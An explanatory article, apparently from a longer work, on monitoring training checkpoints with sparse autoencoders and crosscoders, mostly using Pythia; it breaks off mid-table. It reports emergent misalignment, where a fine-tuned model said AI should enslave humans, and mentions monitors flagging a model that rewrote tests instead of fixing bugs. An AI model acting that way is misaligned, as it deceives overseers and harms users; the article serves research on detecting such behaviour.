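# Monitoring checkpoints throughout a training run to detect emerging features and behaviours

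## What a checkpoint series is and what can be measured on it

Checkpoint monitoring means examining copies of a machine-learning model saved at successive points in its training to find out when the model acquired an ability, habit or internal structure. Most of the work concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots, whose abilities nobody programs by hand. Checkpoint monitoring is part of developmental interpretability, which studies how a model's internal structures form, whereas most interpretability research examines finished models. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) compares the field to embryology.

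Some researchers study checkpoints to explain a model that already exists. Others hope to notice a dangerous change during training, early enough to stop the run or redo part of it. Nearly all published experiments aim to explain models, and most use small open ones.

### Training steps and checkpoints

A language model is a long series of calculations that use numbers called weights, often billions of them. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them over many steps. In each training step, the training program feeds the model a batch of text, measures how badly it predicted each next token (a word or a piece of one), calculates how to change each weight to reduce that error, called the loss, and adjusts every weight slightly in that direction. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes the Pythia family of open models, in which a full run takes 143,000 steps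 and each step covers 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one training step. Engineers save checkpoints mainly so that they can resume a run after a hardware failure instead of starting over. Some checkpoints also contain the optimizer state, the running averages of past updates that the training program uses to size the next one. Researchers can still run and study the model without it, but they cannot resume training exactly where it left off.

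A checkpoint series is the ordered set of checkpoints from one training run that researchers compare. Whether a series is dense depends on how quickly the change they are studying happens. A gap of 1,000 steps between checkpoints is short for a change that takes 50,000 steps, but too long to follow one that takes 100.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Pretraining is the long first phase of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token across hundreds of billions of tokens or more. The resulting model can continue any text but does not reliably follow instructions.

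Supervised fine-tuning continues training on a much smaller set of prompts paired with the responses the developer wants. Many researchers do it with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes each original weight matrix *W* and trains only two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, so that the model uses *W* + *BA* in place of *W*. A checkpoint then needs to hold only *B* and *A*, so saving one every few steps takes very little storage.

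In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, such as fixing a bug, without being shown an example answer. A scoring rule assigns the attempt a reward, perhaps by running the tests, and the update makes high-reward behaviour more likely. One complete attempt is called a rollout. The training data comes from the model itself, so it changes as the model changes.

Much of the safety work on checkpoints tries to catch emergent misalignment, which is broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow task. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks whose answers contained security holes without mentioning them. On selected questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, such as that AI should enslave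 humans, and the original model never did. The effect did not appear when the training prompts openly requested insecure code. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the misalignment as uneven across evaluation questions, so a short test could easily miss it.

### Activations, features and sparse autoencoders

As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called activations. Activations depend on the input as well as the weights, so comparing them between two checkpoints requires running the same text through both.

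Reading activations one number (one "neuron") at a time mostly fails, because a single neuron can respond to unrelated things. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that responds to both cats and cars. A leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores far more features than it has neurons, with some interference between them. A feature here is a direction in the activations that responds to a recognisable property of the input, such as French text or a person's name. Superposition is possible because the number of *almost* perpendicular directions in a space of *n* dimensions grows exponentially with *n*, even though only *n* directions can be exactly perpendicular to each other.

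The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the usual tool for finding such directions. It is a small separate network that rewrites an activation vector *h* as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. An encoder *E* turns *h* into a list of feature strengths *z*, several times longer than *h* itself, and a decoder *D* tries to rebuild *h* from that list. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, give the standard training objective, averaged over a large body of text:

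$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\left[\,\|h - D(z)\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|z\|_1\,\right], \qquad z = E(h)$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. The right-hand term is the sum of the feature strengths multiplied by *λ*, and minimising it pushes most of them to zero. Penalising the number of active features would be more direct, but its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so gradient-based training can't use it. Designers usually also fix the length of each decoder direction, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking every entry of *z* and stretching the decoder to compensate, without making *z* any sparser. A common variant drops the penalty and keeps only the *k* largest strengths.

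An SAE produces a numbered list of unnamed directions. People or other language models then name each direction by reading the passages on which it is strongest. The list also depends on how well the SAE's makers tuned it. Barez and colleagues report that 10 to 50% of the entries in a poorly tuned SAE may never activate. If an SAE doesn't find a feature, that is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it.

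### Outputs, activations and the loss surface

Researchers can take three rather different sorts of measurement on a checkpoint, and the dates they yield need not agree.

Testing outputs means giving the checkpoint prompts and scoring its answers, or the probabilities it assigns to them. This takes little compute and directly measures behaviour, which is what people ultimately care about. A positive result shows that the behaviour is present, but a negative result is much weaker evidence that it is absent, because the test may not include the right prompt. For example, when Betley and colleagues asked their insecure-code models to answer ordinary questions in the form of Python strings, all of the models gave misaligned answers more often, including models that had shown no emergent misalignment under the original wording.

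Outputs can also mislead about when a model learned something. The last operation in a language model multiplies the final activation vector *h* by a matrix called the readout, which has one row *w* for every token *v*, so the token's score is ℓ = *h* · *w*. Training changes both *h* and *w*. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) split the change in a token's score between two checkpoints into three parts: the change in *h* multiplied by the old *w*, the old *h* multiplied by the change in *w*, and the product of the two changes. They point out that the scores alone cannot show which part was responsible. For example, after the prompt "The keys to the cabinet" at step 1,000 of Pythia-1B, "is" scores higher than "are", but the order reverses if the same activation vector is multiplied by the readout from the end of training. They also trained small models of 31 million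 parameters that differed only in how fast the readout learned. A faster readout closed the gap between activations and outputs sooner and hardly changed the final loss. They ran each configuration only once and at a very small scale, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the date at which a behaviour appears early in training may partly depend on how fast the readout learned.

Measurements on activations bypass the readout. Besides SAEs, researchers use linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a property, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural, from the activations alone. The standing objection, which Kendiukhov sets out, is that a successful probe shows only that the information is present. The model may not use it, and a powerful probe may have learned the task by itself. Researchers respond by pushing the activations along the direction the probe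 found and checking whether the outputs change. A change is evidence of causal influence at that checkpoint, but it does not show that the model will ever act on the information unprompted.

The remaining measurement, the local learning coefficient, concerns the weights. Some small changes to a model's weights raise the loss steeply and others leave it almost unchanged, and two models with similar losses can differ greatly in how the loss responds to such changes. The coefficient summarises this in one number, an estimate of how degenerate the loss landscape (the loss as a function of all the weights) is around the current weights. It is useful for monitoring because researchers don't have to guess in advance which behaviour to test for. However, they can't tell from a jump in the number what the model learned or whether it matters, and have to go back to outputs and activations to find out.

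### Comparing checkpoints, and watching a run

The simplest use of checkpoints is to compare two of them. Betley and colleagues asked GPT-4o the same questions before and after fine-tuning and found misalignment rates of 0% and 20%. This comparison shows that fine-tuning caused the change, but not when during fine-tuning it happened.

They needed a series of checkpoints to establish the timing. They fine-tuned several copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, some on insecure code and some on secure code, and tested a checkpoint every 10 steps. The probabilities the two groups assigned to misaligned answers moved together at first and began to diverge after around 40 steps. Their skill at the coding task had apparently diverged earlier. Checkpoints from only the start and end of each run would have given no evidence about which divergence came first.

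This was still a study of finished runs, as is almost everything else in the literature. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) traced features through Pythia with a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on several checkpoints at once so that they share one list of features. The researchers fitted the crosscoder to 32 checkpoints, the last from step 143,000, so their account of the features at step 1,000 draws on what the model later became. Someone watching the same run live would have had only twelve checkpoints at step 1,000 and no knowledge of the features still to come, and would have had to decide whether to continue. Live monitoring therefore requires developers to decide beforehand what to measure and what reading counts as alarming, and to get the reading in time to act on it. Barez and colleagues describe such a loop, in which developers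 monitor a quantity, intervene when it leaves a range they set in advance, and then test again. They know of no published system that carries out the whole loop at scale.

Reinforcement learning allows another form of live oversight, monitoring rollouts, which people sometimes confuse with checkpoint monitoring. The model produces rollouts throughout the run, so software or a second model can read them as they appear and flag, for example, an attempt that rewrote the tests instead of fixing the bug. This shows how the model behaves on the training tasks without generating extra samples, but it misses any habit those tasks don't bring out. In checkpoint testing, the tester chooses the questions and gives the same ones to a fixed copy of the model each time, which makes results from different steps comparable. A developer might well want both, but a clean result from one is little evidence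 that the other would find nothing.

### The Pythia suite

Much of this research relies on Pythia, a public checkpoint series. Biderman and colleagues trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, once on the Pile, a public text collection, and once on a version of it with near-duplicates removed. Each of the 16 models has 154 checkpoints, saved at step 0, at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on, doubling up to 512, and then every 1,000 steps from 1,000 to 143,000. The training data is public and its order is known, so a researcher who finds a change between two checkpoints can look up exactly which text the model was trained on between them.

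A study of only the last five Pythia checkpoints, from step 139,000 to step 143,000, would cover less than 3% of the run and miss most of the events that researchers have found in it. Ge and colleagues found that features present from random initialisation drop suddenly and recover around step 128 before slowly fading. Most other features start to form around step 1,000, and at about that point most feature directions turn sharply, becoming nearly perpendicular to their earlier versions. He and colleagues place the main reorganisation of the readout between steps 512 and 1,600, though these dates are rough because the public suite has only one checkpoint strictly between steps 512 and 2,000. The study would also miss a change in the middle of the run. In models of 2.8 billion parameters or more, Biderman and colleagues found that accuracy on some tasks began to track how often the relevant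 terms occurred in the training data, but only after step 65,000. In the last five checkpoints, this correlation would seem to have been present throughout training.

Evenly spaced checkpoints can also miss early changes. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024), a study of when models memorise their training text, used checkpoints from step 0 and every thousandth step up to 95,000, and left out the early doubling checkpoints to keep its intervals equal. That was reasonable for its purpose, but with no checkpoints between the random weights at step 0 and step 1,000, the series cannot show the episode at step 128.

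The suite also has faults. The same memorisation study excluded the 2.8-billion-parameter model because its checkpoints might not match the published data order. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) reports that the released Pythia-1B checkpoints have had a defect since they were first uploaded, which users cannot repair. The cabinet example comes from Pythia-1B, although He and colleagues also found activations running ahead of outputs in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. A single run may also be unusual, so *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 more, giving ten random seeds at each of five sizes. Training was largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions.

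Pythia's short training run is harder to remedy. *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition* (2024) notes that Pythia was trained on only about a tenth as many tokens as OLMo, another open model with public checkpoints, and argues that Pythia therefore shows mostly the early part of pretraining. The suite also has no checkpoints from fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, so anyone who wants to find when emergent misalignment begins has to train a model and save their own checkpoints, as Betley and colleagues did.

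## Following the same feature across many checkpoints

To date a feature's appearance, a researcher has to recognise the same feature at other checkpoints. If a separate SAE is trained on each checkpoint, features can't be matched by their position in the dictionary, because the order of features in each SAE's dictionary is arbitrary. Entry 70 may respond to French text in one dictionary and to closing brackets in the next.

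Renumbering the entries wouldn't be enough, because separately trained dictionaries don't contain the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations and varied only the random seed. SAEs with 131,000 entries, trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features across seeds. SAEs that keep the *k* largest strengths depended more on the seed than SAEs with the sparsity penalty described earlier.

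More encouragingly, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that the features that recur across seeds accounted for most of the SAEs' ability to reconstruct activations and preserve the model's predictions. The other features each had little effect and mostly responded to rare surface forms. Experiments on synthetic data with known features suggested that this instability can arise because several true features share a small subspace, which every SAE finds but each seed divides into different directions.

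If a feature is missing from a later checkpoint's dictionary, the model may have lost it, or the dictionary may have missed it simply because it was trained with a different random seed. To tell these apart, researchers need a definition of "the same feature". Matching features by direction works poorly, because most directions in Pythia turn sharply around step 1,000. It is more promising to match them by input, so that a feature at step 5,000 counts as the one from step 2,000 if it responds to the same text. Researchers can apply this definition after training separate dictionaries, by pairing entries that fire on the same passages, or build it into the dictionary's training by using a crosscoder.

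### How a crosscoder works

Lindsey and colleagues introduced the crosscoder in 2024 to follow features across the layers of one model, and Ge and colleagues adapted it to the checkpoints of a training run.

Fitting one begins with running the same text through every checkpoint, so that each token *x* has one activation vector *h*ₜ(*x*) per checkpoint *t*. Each checkpoint has its own encoder matrix *E*ₜ. The crosscoder multiplies each activation vector by the matching encoder, adds up the results, and applies a function σ that sets weak values to zero. This gives a single list of feature strengths, *z*(*x*), which all the checkpoints share. Each checkpoint also has its own decoder *D*ₜ, which tries to rebuild that checkpoint's activation from the shared list:

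$$z(x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{t} E_t\,h_t(x) + b\Big), \qquad \hat h_t(x) = D_t\,z(x) + c_t$$

The vectors *b* and *c*ₜ are learned constants. Feature 70 has one strength on a given token across all checkpoints, but a separate decoder vector at each checkpoint. That vector can change direction and length over the run while the feature keeps the same number.

Training minimises the following loss, averaged over a large body of text:

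$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{t} \|h_t(x) - \hat h_t(x)\|_2^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_{t}\sum_{i} \Omega\big(z_i(x)\,\|d_{t,i}\|_2\big)$$

Here *d*ₜ,ᵢ is the decoder direction of feature *i* at checkpoint *t*. The first sum is the reconstruction error over all checkpoints. The second penalizes each feature at each checkpoint according to the size of its contribution, which is its strength multiplied by the length of its decoder direction. Ω is an increasing function, and the simplest choice returns its input unchanged. Ordinary SAEs usually fix the decoder lengths, but a crosscoder can't, because the lengths show when a feature is present. Including them in the penalty prevents training from lowering it by shrinking a feature's strength and lengthening its decoder directions to compensate.

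Suppose a feature exists at a late checkpoint but not at an early one. Because the checkpoints share the same strengths, the feature still has a positive strength on every relevant token at the early checkpoint. If its early decoder direction had any length, it would increase the first sum by adding a useless vector to the early reconstruction, and the length itself would increase the second sum. A length of zero avoids both increases. The length, called the decoder norm, therefore measures how strongly the feature is present at each checkpoint.

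### A toy example

Take three checkpoints, A, B and C, of a model whose activations are just two numbers. Feature 1 responds to French text and is present throughout, although its direction turns between A and B. Feature 2 responds to repeated text and is absent at A, weak at B and strong at C. The crosscoder should learn these decoder directions:

| | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B | Checkpoint C |
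|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 (French text) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Feature 2 (repeated text) | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0) | (1, 0) |

On a token of repeated English text, the shared strengths are 0 for feature 1 and 2 for feature 2. Multiplying by the decoders gives (0, 0) at A, (1, 0) at B and (2, 0) at C. Matching features by direction would have paired the French text feature at A with the repeated text feature at C, since both point along (1, 0).

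Suppose Ω returns its input, λ is 0.1, and feature 2 has a decoder norm of 0.5 at A. The feature would then contribute 2 × 0.5 = 1 at A, where the true activation is zero. This would raise the squared error by 1 and the penalty by 0.1, so training pushes the norm at A to zero. At B, a contribution of *c* gives a loss of (1 − *c*)² + 0.1*c*, which is smallest at *c* = 0.95, so the penalty pulls the estimate slightly below the true value of 1. The penalty would also set any true contribution smaller than 0.05 to exactly zero. A zero norm can therefore mean that a feature is present but too weak to outweigh the penalty, and a slowly growing feature will seem to begin a little later than it did.

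Other designs choose the active features differently. The crosscoder in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025), which compares a base model with its chat-tuned version, multiplies each feature's strength by the sum of its two decoder norms and keeps only the largest products in each batch of text. Ge and colleagues keep a penalty but replace the simple Ω with one that levels off, so that a large contribution is penalised hardly more than a moderate one. They also count a feature as active at a given checkpoint only if its strength multiplied by its decoder norm there exceeds a learned threshold. A side effect is that absent features retain small positive norms, so a feature counts as present only if its norm is above some cut-off.

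Decoder norms can be compared only across checkpoints of the same feature, not between features. Doubling a feature's activation strengths and halving all its decoder norms changes neither the reconstruction nor the penalty, so only the relative changes in a feature's norm over training are informative. Ge and colleagues therefore scale each feature's norms to a maximum of 1 when they plot them.

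They also used linear probes to test whether the norm is a valid measure. For each feature in a small crosscoder and each checkpoint, they trained a probe to predict from that checkpoint's activations alone whether the feature was active on a token. The probes made fewer errors where the norm was higher, with an average correlation of −0.867 between norm and error. This is good evidence that features with a low norm at a checkpoint are hard to read from its activations. But the probes' labels came from the crosscoder, so the test can't show that the crosscoder had found the right features.

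### What the crosscoders found in Pythia

Ge and colleagues fitted crosscoders to a middle layer of Pythia-160M and of Pythia-6.9B, with up to 98,304 features for the small model and 32,768 for the large one. Of their 32 checkpoints, 20 came from before step 10,000 and 12 covered the rest of the run. At each checkpoint, the crosscoder reconstructed the activations about as accurately and sparsely as an SAE trained on that checkpoint alone, so sharing one set of features across checkpoints reduced accuracy only slightly.

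After the sharp turn near step 1,000, feature directions kept rotating slowly, and those at the final checkpoint still clearly resembled those just after the turn. Matching features by direction would therefore work reasonably well between checkpoints after the turn, but would fail between a checkpoint before it and one after it.

Two further training runs of Pythia-160M with different seeds showed the same pattern, with some features present from initialisation and others beginning to rise around step 1,000. The pattern also held when the researchers fitted the crosscoder to a different text collection or to only 16 checkpoints. It appeared in a GPT-2 model from Stanford too, but there the initial features seemed weak at the very start and peaked later. Ge and colleagues attribute this to the part of the activation that encodes a token's position, which is very large at first in that model.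 They rescale activations to the same average size at every checkpoint, so the decoder norm measures a feature's size relative to the rest of the activation. A large position signal therefore makes everything else look small.

Once formed, most features had norms above the researchers' cut-off at more than 60% of the checkpoints. Because the checkpoints are closer together early in training, a feature's share of checkpoints can differ from its share of training. For example, a feature present from step 102,000 to the end lasts for more than a quarter of the run but appears at only four of the 32 checkpoints (13%), while one present from step 1,000 to the end appears at 21 (66%).

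Some features formed abruptly and others over a long stretch of training. In Pythia-6.9B, the researchers used simple rules to identify known types of features. Previous-token features, which respond to the token just before the current one, arose at about steps 1,000 to 5,000. Induction features, which fire when a token recurs and help predict that whatever followed it before will follow again, arose mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000, as did features that respond throughout a particular kind of context. This order fits the earlier finding that the model's induction mechanism relies on its previous-token mechanism.

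Complex features tend to arrive later, but the tendency is weaker than this example suggests. The researchers had Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4 rate the complexity of 100 random features of Pythia-160M on a scale from 1 (a single word) to 5 (varied contexts with a common theme). The correlation between these ratings and the step at which each feature peaked was *r* = 0.309. This is unlikely to be chance (*p* = 0.002), but complexity accounts for only about 10% of the variation in timing (*r*² ≈ 0.095), too little to predict when a particular feature will arrive.

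Much of the drop in loss came before most features formed. To explain this, Ge and colleagues compared the model's predictions with simple statistics of the text. Early in training, the predictions quickly came to match how often each token occurs and how often each token follows another, and the loss approached the lowest value possible using those statistics alone. They suggest that the model first learns these frequencies and only then builds large numbers of overlapping features. The evidence is correlational, but it is a reason not to assume that every large early change in loss comes from a recognisable feature.

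### Testing whether the model uses a feature

A high decoder norm shows that a feature is present, which leaves open whether the model's answers depend on it. Ge and colleagues tested this on short grammatical and copying tasks, with 1,000 prompts each. For subject–verb agreement, they paired each prompt *x* with a corrupted version *x̃* whose subject had the other number, and took as their measure *m* the gap between the scores of the right and wrong verb forms. They estimated each feature's contribution as

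$$\text{attr}_i = \big[z_i(x) - z_i(\tilde x)\big]\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial z_i}$$

The bracket is how much the feature's strength differs between the two prompts, and the derivative is how sensitive the outcome is to that strength. A single derivative can mislead when the relationship is curved, so they averaged it over ten points between the two prompts, a method called integrated gradients.

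For sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", features for plural nouns emerged first. Features that mark the phrase between subject and verb, or the end of that phrase, emerged later, and three of these were each the largest contributor at different points in the run. The model had replaced some of the features it used to produce its answer, which task accuracy alone could not have shown.

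The estimates are approximations, so the researchers checked them by removing features. Deleting a few tens of the top-ranked features severely reduced performance, and keeping only those features restored it, while random sets of the same size had far less effect. In a harder task, the model had to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Removing the top features damaged performance on this task too, but keeping only them didn't restore it, probably because the task needs many other features as well.

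Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, turned this kind of estimate into a measure for comparing checkpoints. They started from the relative decoder norm, which for two checkpoints is the second norm divided by the sum of both. In the toy example, comparing A with C gives 0.5 for French text, which is shared, and 1 for repeated text, which is new. But this ranks every feature in the dictionary, relevant to the task or not. They therefore replaced the norm with the indirect effect (IE), the change in the outcome when the feature's strength is set to zero:

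$$\text{IE}_i = m(x \mid z_i = 0) - m(x), \qquad m(x) = \log p(\text{wrong} \mid x) - \log p(\text{correct} \mid x)$$

A positive value means that deleting the feature pushes the model towards the wrong answer. The Relative Indirect Effect (RelIE) of feature *i* for checkpoints 1 and 2 is then

$$\text{RelIE}_i = \frac{|\text{IE}_i^{(2)}|}{|\text{IE}_i^{(1)}| + |\text{IE}_i^{(2)}|}$$

If deleting a feature changes the outcome by 0.1 at the first checkpoint and 0.3 at the second, its RelIE is 0.75. With three checkpoints, each gets its share of the total, and the shares add up to 1. The measure discards the overall size of the effects and their sign. Effects of 0.001 and 0.003 also give 0.75, so the researchers first select the features with the largest effects. Because the measure uses absolute values, a feature that helps at one checkpoint and does equal harm at the next scores 0.5, the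 same as a feature whose effect stays constant.

Bayazit and colleagues applied this to models of about one billion parameters from the Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM families, fitting crosscoders with 16,384 features to pairs and triplets of checkpoints. They chose checkpoints where accuracy on grammar tests jumped or the activations changed markedly. For Pythia these came after 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, or roughly steps 64, 512, 2,000 and 143,000. These are some of the features from the triplet that left out the earliest checkpoint, with the RelIE shares for subject–verb agreement:

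| What the feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word ending "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| "man", as a word or part of one | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Multi-word nouns, especially in scientific writing | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

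Accuracy had passed 90% by 4 billion tokens and then stayed level, but many of the most important features at that point differed from those at the end. The important features generally shifted from particular word pieces towards broader grammatical categories. In BLOOM, a multilingual model, features that served several languages replaced some early features for a single language. Languages written in the Latin script shared the most features. Hindi shared few with the others beyond those for punctuation and brackets.

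The "man" feature is harder to explain. Its effect almost vanished at 4 billion tokens and returned later. Three checkpoints can't show whether the model temporarily stopped using the feature or the crosscoder assigned its role to another feature in between. Bayazit and colleagues found features with this pattern generally harder to interpret. They also warn that the conclusions depend on which checkpoints are included. Checkpoints far apart in training gave worse reconstructions and more features that never activate. Like Ge and colleagues, they calculated effects using integrated gradients, so a high RelIE is better treated as a reason to run a deletion test than as a substitute for one.

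### A shared dictionary for the output weights

Both studies had to run hundreds of millions of tokens through every checkpoint. He and colleagues instead fitted a shared dictionary to the readout. Each vocabulary token has one readout row per checkpoint, so the dictionary is trained on vocabulary tokens instead of positions in a text. The encoders combine a token's rows from all checkpoints into one shared list of strengths, and each checkpoint's decoder uses that list to rebuild its own row. A feature here is a group of tokens whose scores move together. The method needs only the saved weights and covers the whole vocabulary, but it gives no information about earlier layers.

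The dictionaries covered 32 checkpoints each of Pythia-160M, 1B and 6.9B and of OLMo-2-7B, and they explained 81 to 92% of the variation in the readout rows. To test whether sharing a dictionary helped, He and colleagues also trained a separate SAE with 8,192 features on each checkpoint of Pythia-160M. A shared dictionary of the same width explained 78% of the variation with about 204 active features per row, while the separate SAEs explained 73 to 82% with between 925 and 1,150. The shared dictionary therefore gave a similar fit with less than a quarter as many active features, and it kept the same feature numbering across checkpoints. The comparison wasn't quite even, because the shared dictionary trained for 300 passes over the vocabulary and the SAEs for 100, and the two weren't matched for sparsity. An SAE trained only on the final checkpoint failed on the early ones.

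The features also affected accuracy on subject–verb agreement. Accuracy was 90% when the researchers decoded activations from step 1,000 of Pythia-1B with the dictionary's version of the final readout. It fell to 49%, about chance, when they removed eight selected features, but was 93% when they instead removed eight comparable random features.

Counts of new features can mislead because they depend on the dictionary's settings, as He and colleagues found. They sorted features by the path of their decoder norm across checkpoints. In their main dictionary for Pythia-1B, which has 24,576 features, 24% peaked early and then decayed, 64% persisted, and 11% emerged late. A dictionary with 8,192 features, fitted to the same checkpoints, gave 41%, 22% and 37%. The choice of checkpoints mattered even more. When they fitted a dictionary only to checkpoints from step 256 onwards, the early-decaying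 share fell to 0.02%. The missing early steps don't fully explain this drop, because removing the steps before 256 from the main dictionary's paths still gave 25%.

The date of the main reorganisation varied much less. In 20 of the 21 dictionaries that they fitted to Pythia models, it fell between steps 512 and 1,600, in line with the turn near step 1,000 that Ge and colleagues saw in the activations. A date pooled over thousands of features seems to be less sensitive to the choice of method than the apparent histories of many individual features.

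### Merging and splitting

A crosscoder could mistakenly give two unrelated features the same number, or split one feature across several numbers. Ge and colleagues argue that the loss discourages merging unrelated features. Suppose that feature 9 stood for French text at early checkpoints and for legal language at late ones. Because a feature's strength is shared across checkpoints, every French sentence would also add the "legal" direction to the late reconstructions, and every contract would add the "French" direction to the early ones. They also report finding no such mixtures when they checked what features respond to. The argument about the loss is convincing when the two features fire on different text, but weaker when they fire on nearly the same tokens, because these errors arise only where one feature fires without the other.

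Ge and colleagues found a case of splitting in their largest crosscoder for Pythia-160M. Three features all responded to long passages with repeated text and contributed to the copying task. Each appeared abruptly, lasted for one unbroken stretch of training, and disappeared abruptly, and the stretches didn't overlap. The researchers then searched dictionaries of different sizes for similar directions. After step 2,000, almost exactly one such feature was active at any checkpoint, but larger dictionaries had more of them over the whole run. The model apparently had one continuing function, which larger dictionaries split into more periods.

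The shared strengths probably cause the splitting. Under the gate that Ge and colleagues use, a feature is active at a checkpoint if its shared strength exceeds the threshold divided by its decoder norm there. A lower norm raises the strength required, so the feature can fire on fewer tokens at one checkpoint than at another, but not on any outside the larger set. If training gradually changes which text a feature responds to, the crosscoder must either fit the change badly or start a new feature, which a large dictionary has room for. Splitting was rare overall and mostly affected features that fire very often, for which small changes in the firing pattern add up to a large error.

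A feature that appears in a crosscoder may therefore be a refinement of an older one. An alert based only on decoder norms would have reported the repeated-text function as new three times. Checking whether a feature with a similar direction has just faded out partly guards against this error. The researchers found the other cases this way, counting two directions as similar when their cosine similarity exceeded 0.7, a high value in a space with hundreds of dimensions.

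### Dictionaries for a run in progress

A crosscoder fitted to a finished series of checkpoints has hindsight because the checkpoints share the same feature strengths. In the toy example, the strength of the repeated-text feature on a token could come only from checkpoints B and C, because checkpoint A has no trace of the feature.

Each new checkpoint adds a term to the sum over encoders, so the whole crosscoder needs refitting. The new fit may not number or divide the features as the old one did. The late-start experiment by He and colleagues suggests that even features of old checkpoints can end up with a different history when the set of checkpoints changes, which happens at every save in a live run.

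He and colleagues tested their dictionaries on eight Pythia checkpoints left out of the fitting. They made an encoder and a decoder for each by interpolating between those of the neighbouring fitted checkpoints. For Pythia-160M, the share of variation explained stayed within about one percentage point of the level on fitted checkpoints. But all eight lay between fitted checkpoints, none came from before step 10,000, and the shared feature strengths were still computed from the full series. The test therefore supports using interpolation to fill gaps in a finished run, but provides little evidence about extending a dictionary to new checkpoints in a live one. A developer could also freeze an existing crosscoder and fit only a new decoder for each arriving checkpoint. This would show whether known features persist, but anything new would appear only as unexplained error.

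*Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) proposes SAE-Track, a method that never needs later checkpoints. It trains an ordinary SAE on the first checkpoint, uses that SAE as the starting point for the second checkpoint's, and so on through the run. Each SAE keeps the previous one's feature numbering and only has to adjust to what has changed. In an example on Pythia-410M, the first SAE needed 300 million tokens and each later one needed at most 15 million. The SAE for the final checkpoint behaved much like one trained from scratch.

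The method relies on activations changing little between checkpoints. Xu and colleagues prove that a small enough learning rate keeps the change from a single step of gradient descent below any chosen amount, provided that the gradients are bounded and the activations depend smoothly on the weights. They acknowledge that real training may not meet these conditions. Most Pythia checkpoints are also 1,000 steps apart, so the bound on the change between them is 1,000 times as large. Activations are least likely to stay similar between checkpoints around step 1,000, where Ge and colleagues saw the feature directions turn most sharply and where monitoring would have the most changes to detect.

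In Pythia-410M, Xu and colleagues found that features for single tokens exist from the start, while features for broader concepts form later and mostly gradually. They also found that a feature's direction often keeps drifting after its meaning has settled, which is another reason not to define a feature's identity by its direction. To check whether the order of training had produced these patterns, they repeated the procedure backwards from the final SAE and found a similar overall pattern. This doesn't show that individual features end up with the same partners in both directions.

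The SAEs are available as training proceeds, but Xu and colleagues' measure of how far a feature has formed can only be computed after training ends. They take the tokens on which the feature is strongest at the final checkpoint, usually 25, and measure how much more similar those tokens' activations are to each other than random tokens' activations are at earlier checkpoints.

SAE-Track also has the opposite weakness from a crosscoder. A crosscoder holds a feature's firing pattern nearly fixed, so a feature that changes its meaning tends to get a new number, which can raise a false alarm about a new feature. SAE-Track holds only the number fixed, so a new feature may take over an old number without raising an alarm. Xu and colleagues document features whose meaning changed in this way, including some that began with one token and ended with another, or with a broader concept. One feature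 fired at first on the word "firm" in all its senses and by the end mainly where it meant a company. Xu and colleagues call strict tracking from the first checkpoint to the last impractical and present the method as a tool for study. A developer who used it for alerts would have to regularly reread the passages on which each feature is strongest.

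## When a feature counts as new

Even when a feature can be followed between checkpoints, when it began depends on how its presence is measured. People use "emergence" for at least three events: the first time a tool detects the feature, the first time deleting the feature changes the model's outputs, and the first time the model's score on some task rises. An onset is the first checkpoint at which a feature or behaviour meets a stated criterion for being present, so each event has its own onset.

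### One feature, three onsets

A hypothetical feature helps a model answer questions whose answers are five tokens long. Without it, the model would give each correct token a probability of 0.30 throughout training. An answer counts as correct only if all five tokens are right. If the tokens are independent, the score is the probability of getting one token right, raised to the fifth power.

| Training step | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 | 6,000 |
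|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature's strength (share of its maximum) | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Probability of each correct token | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
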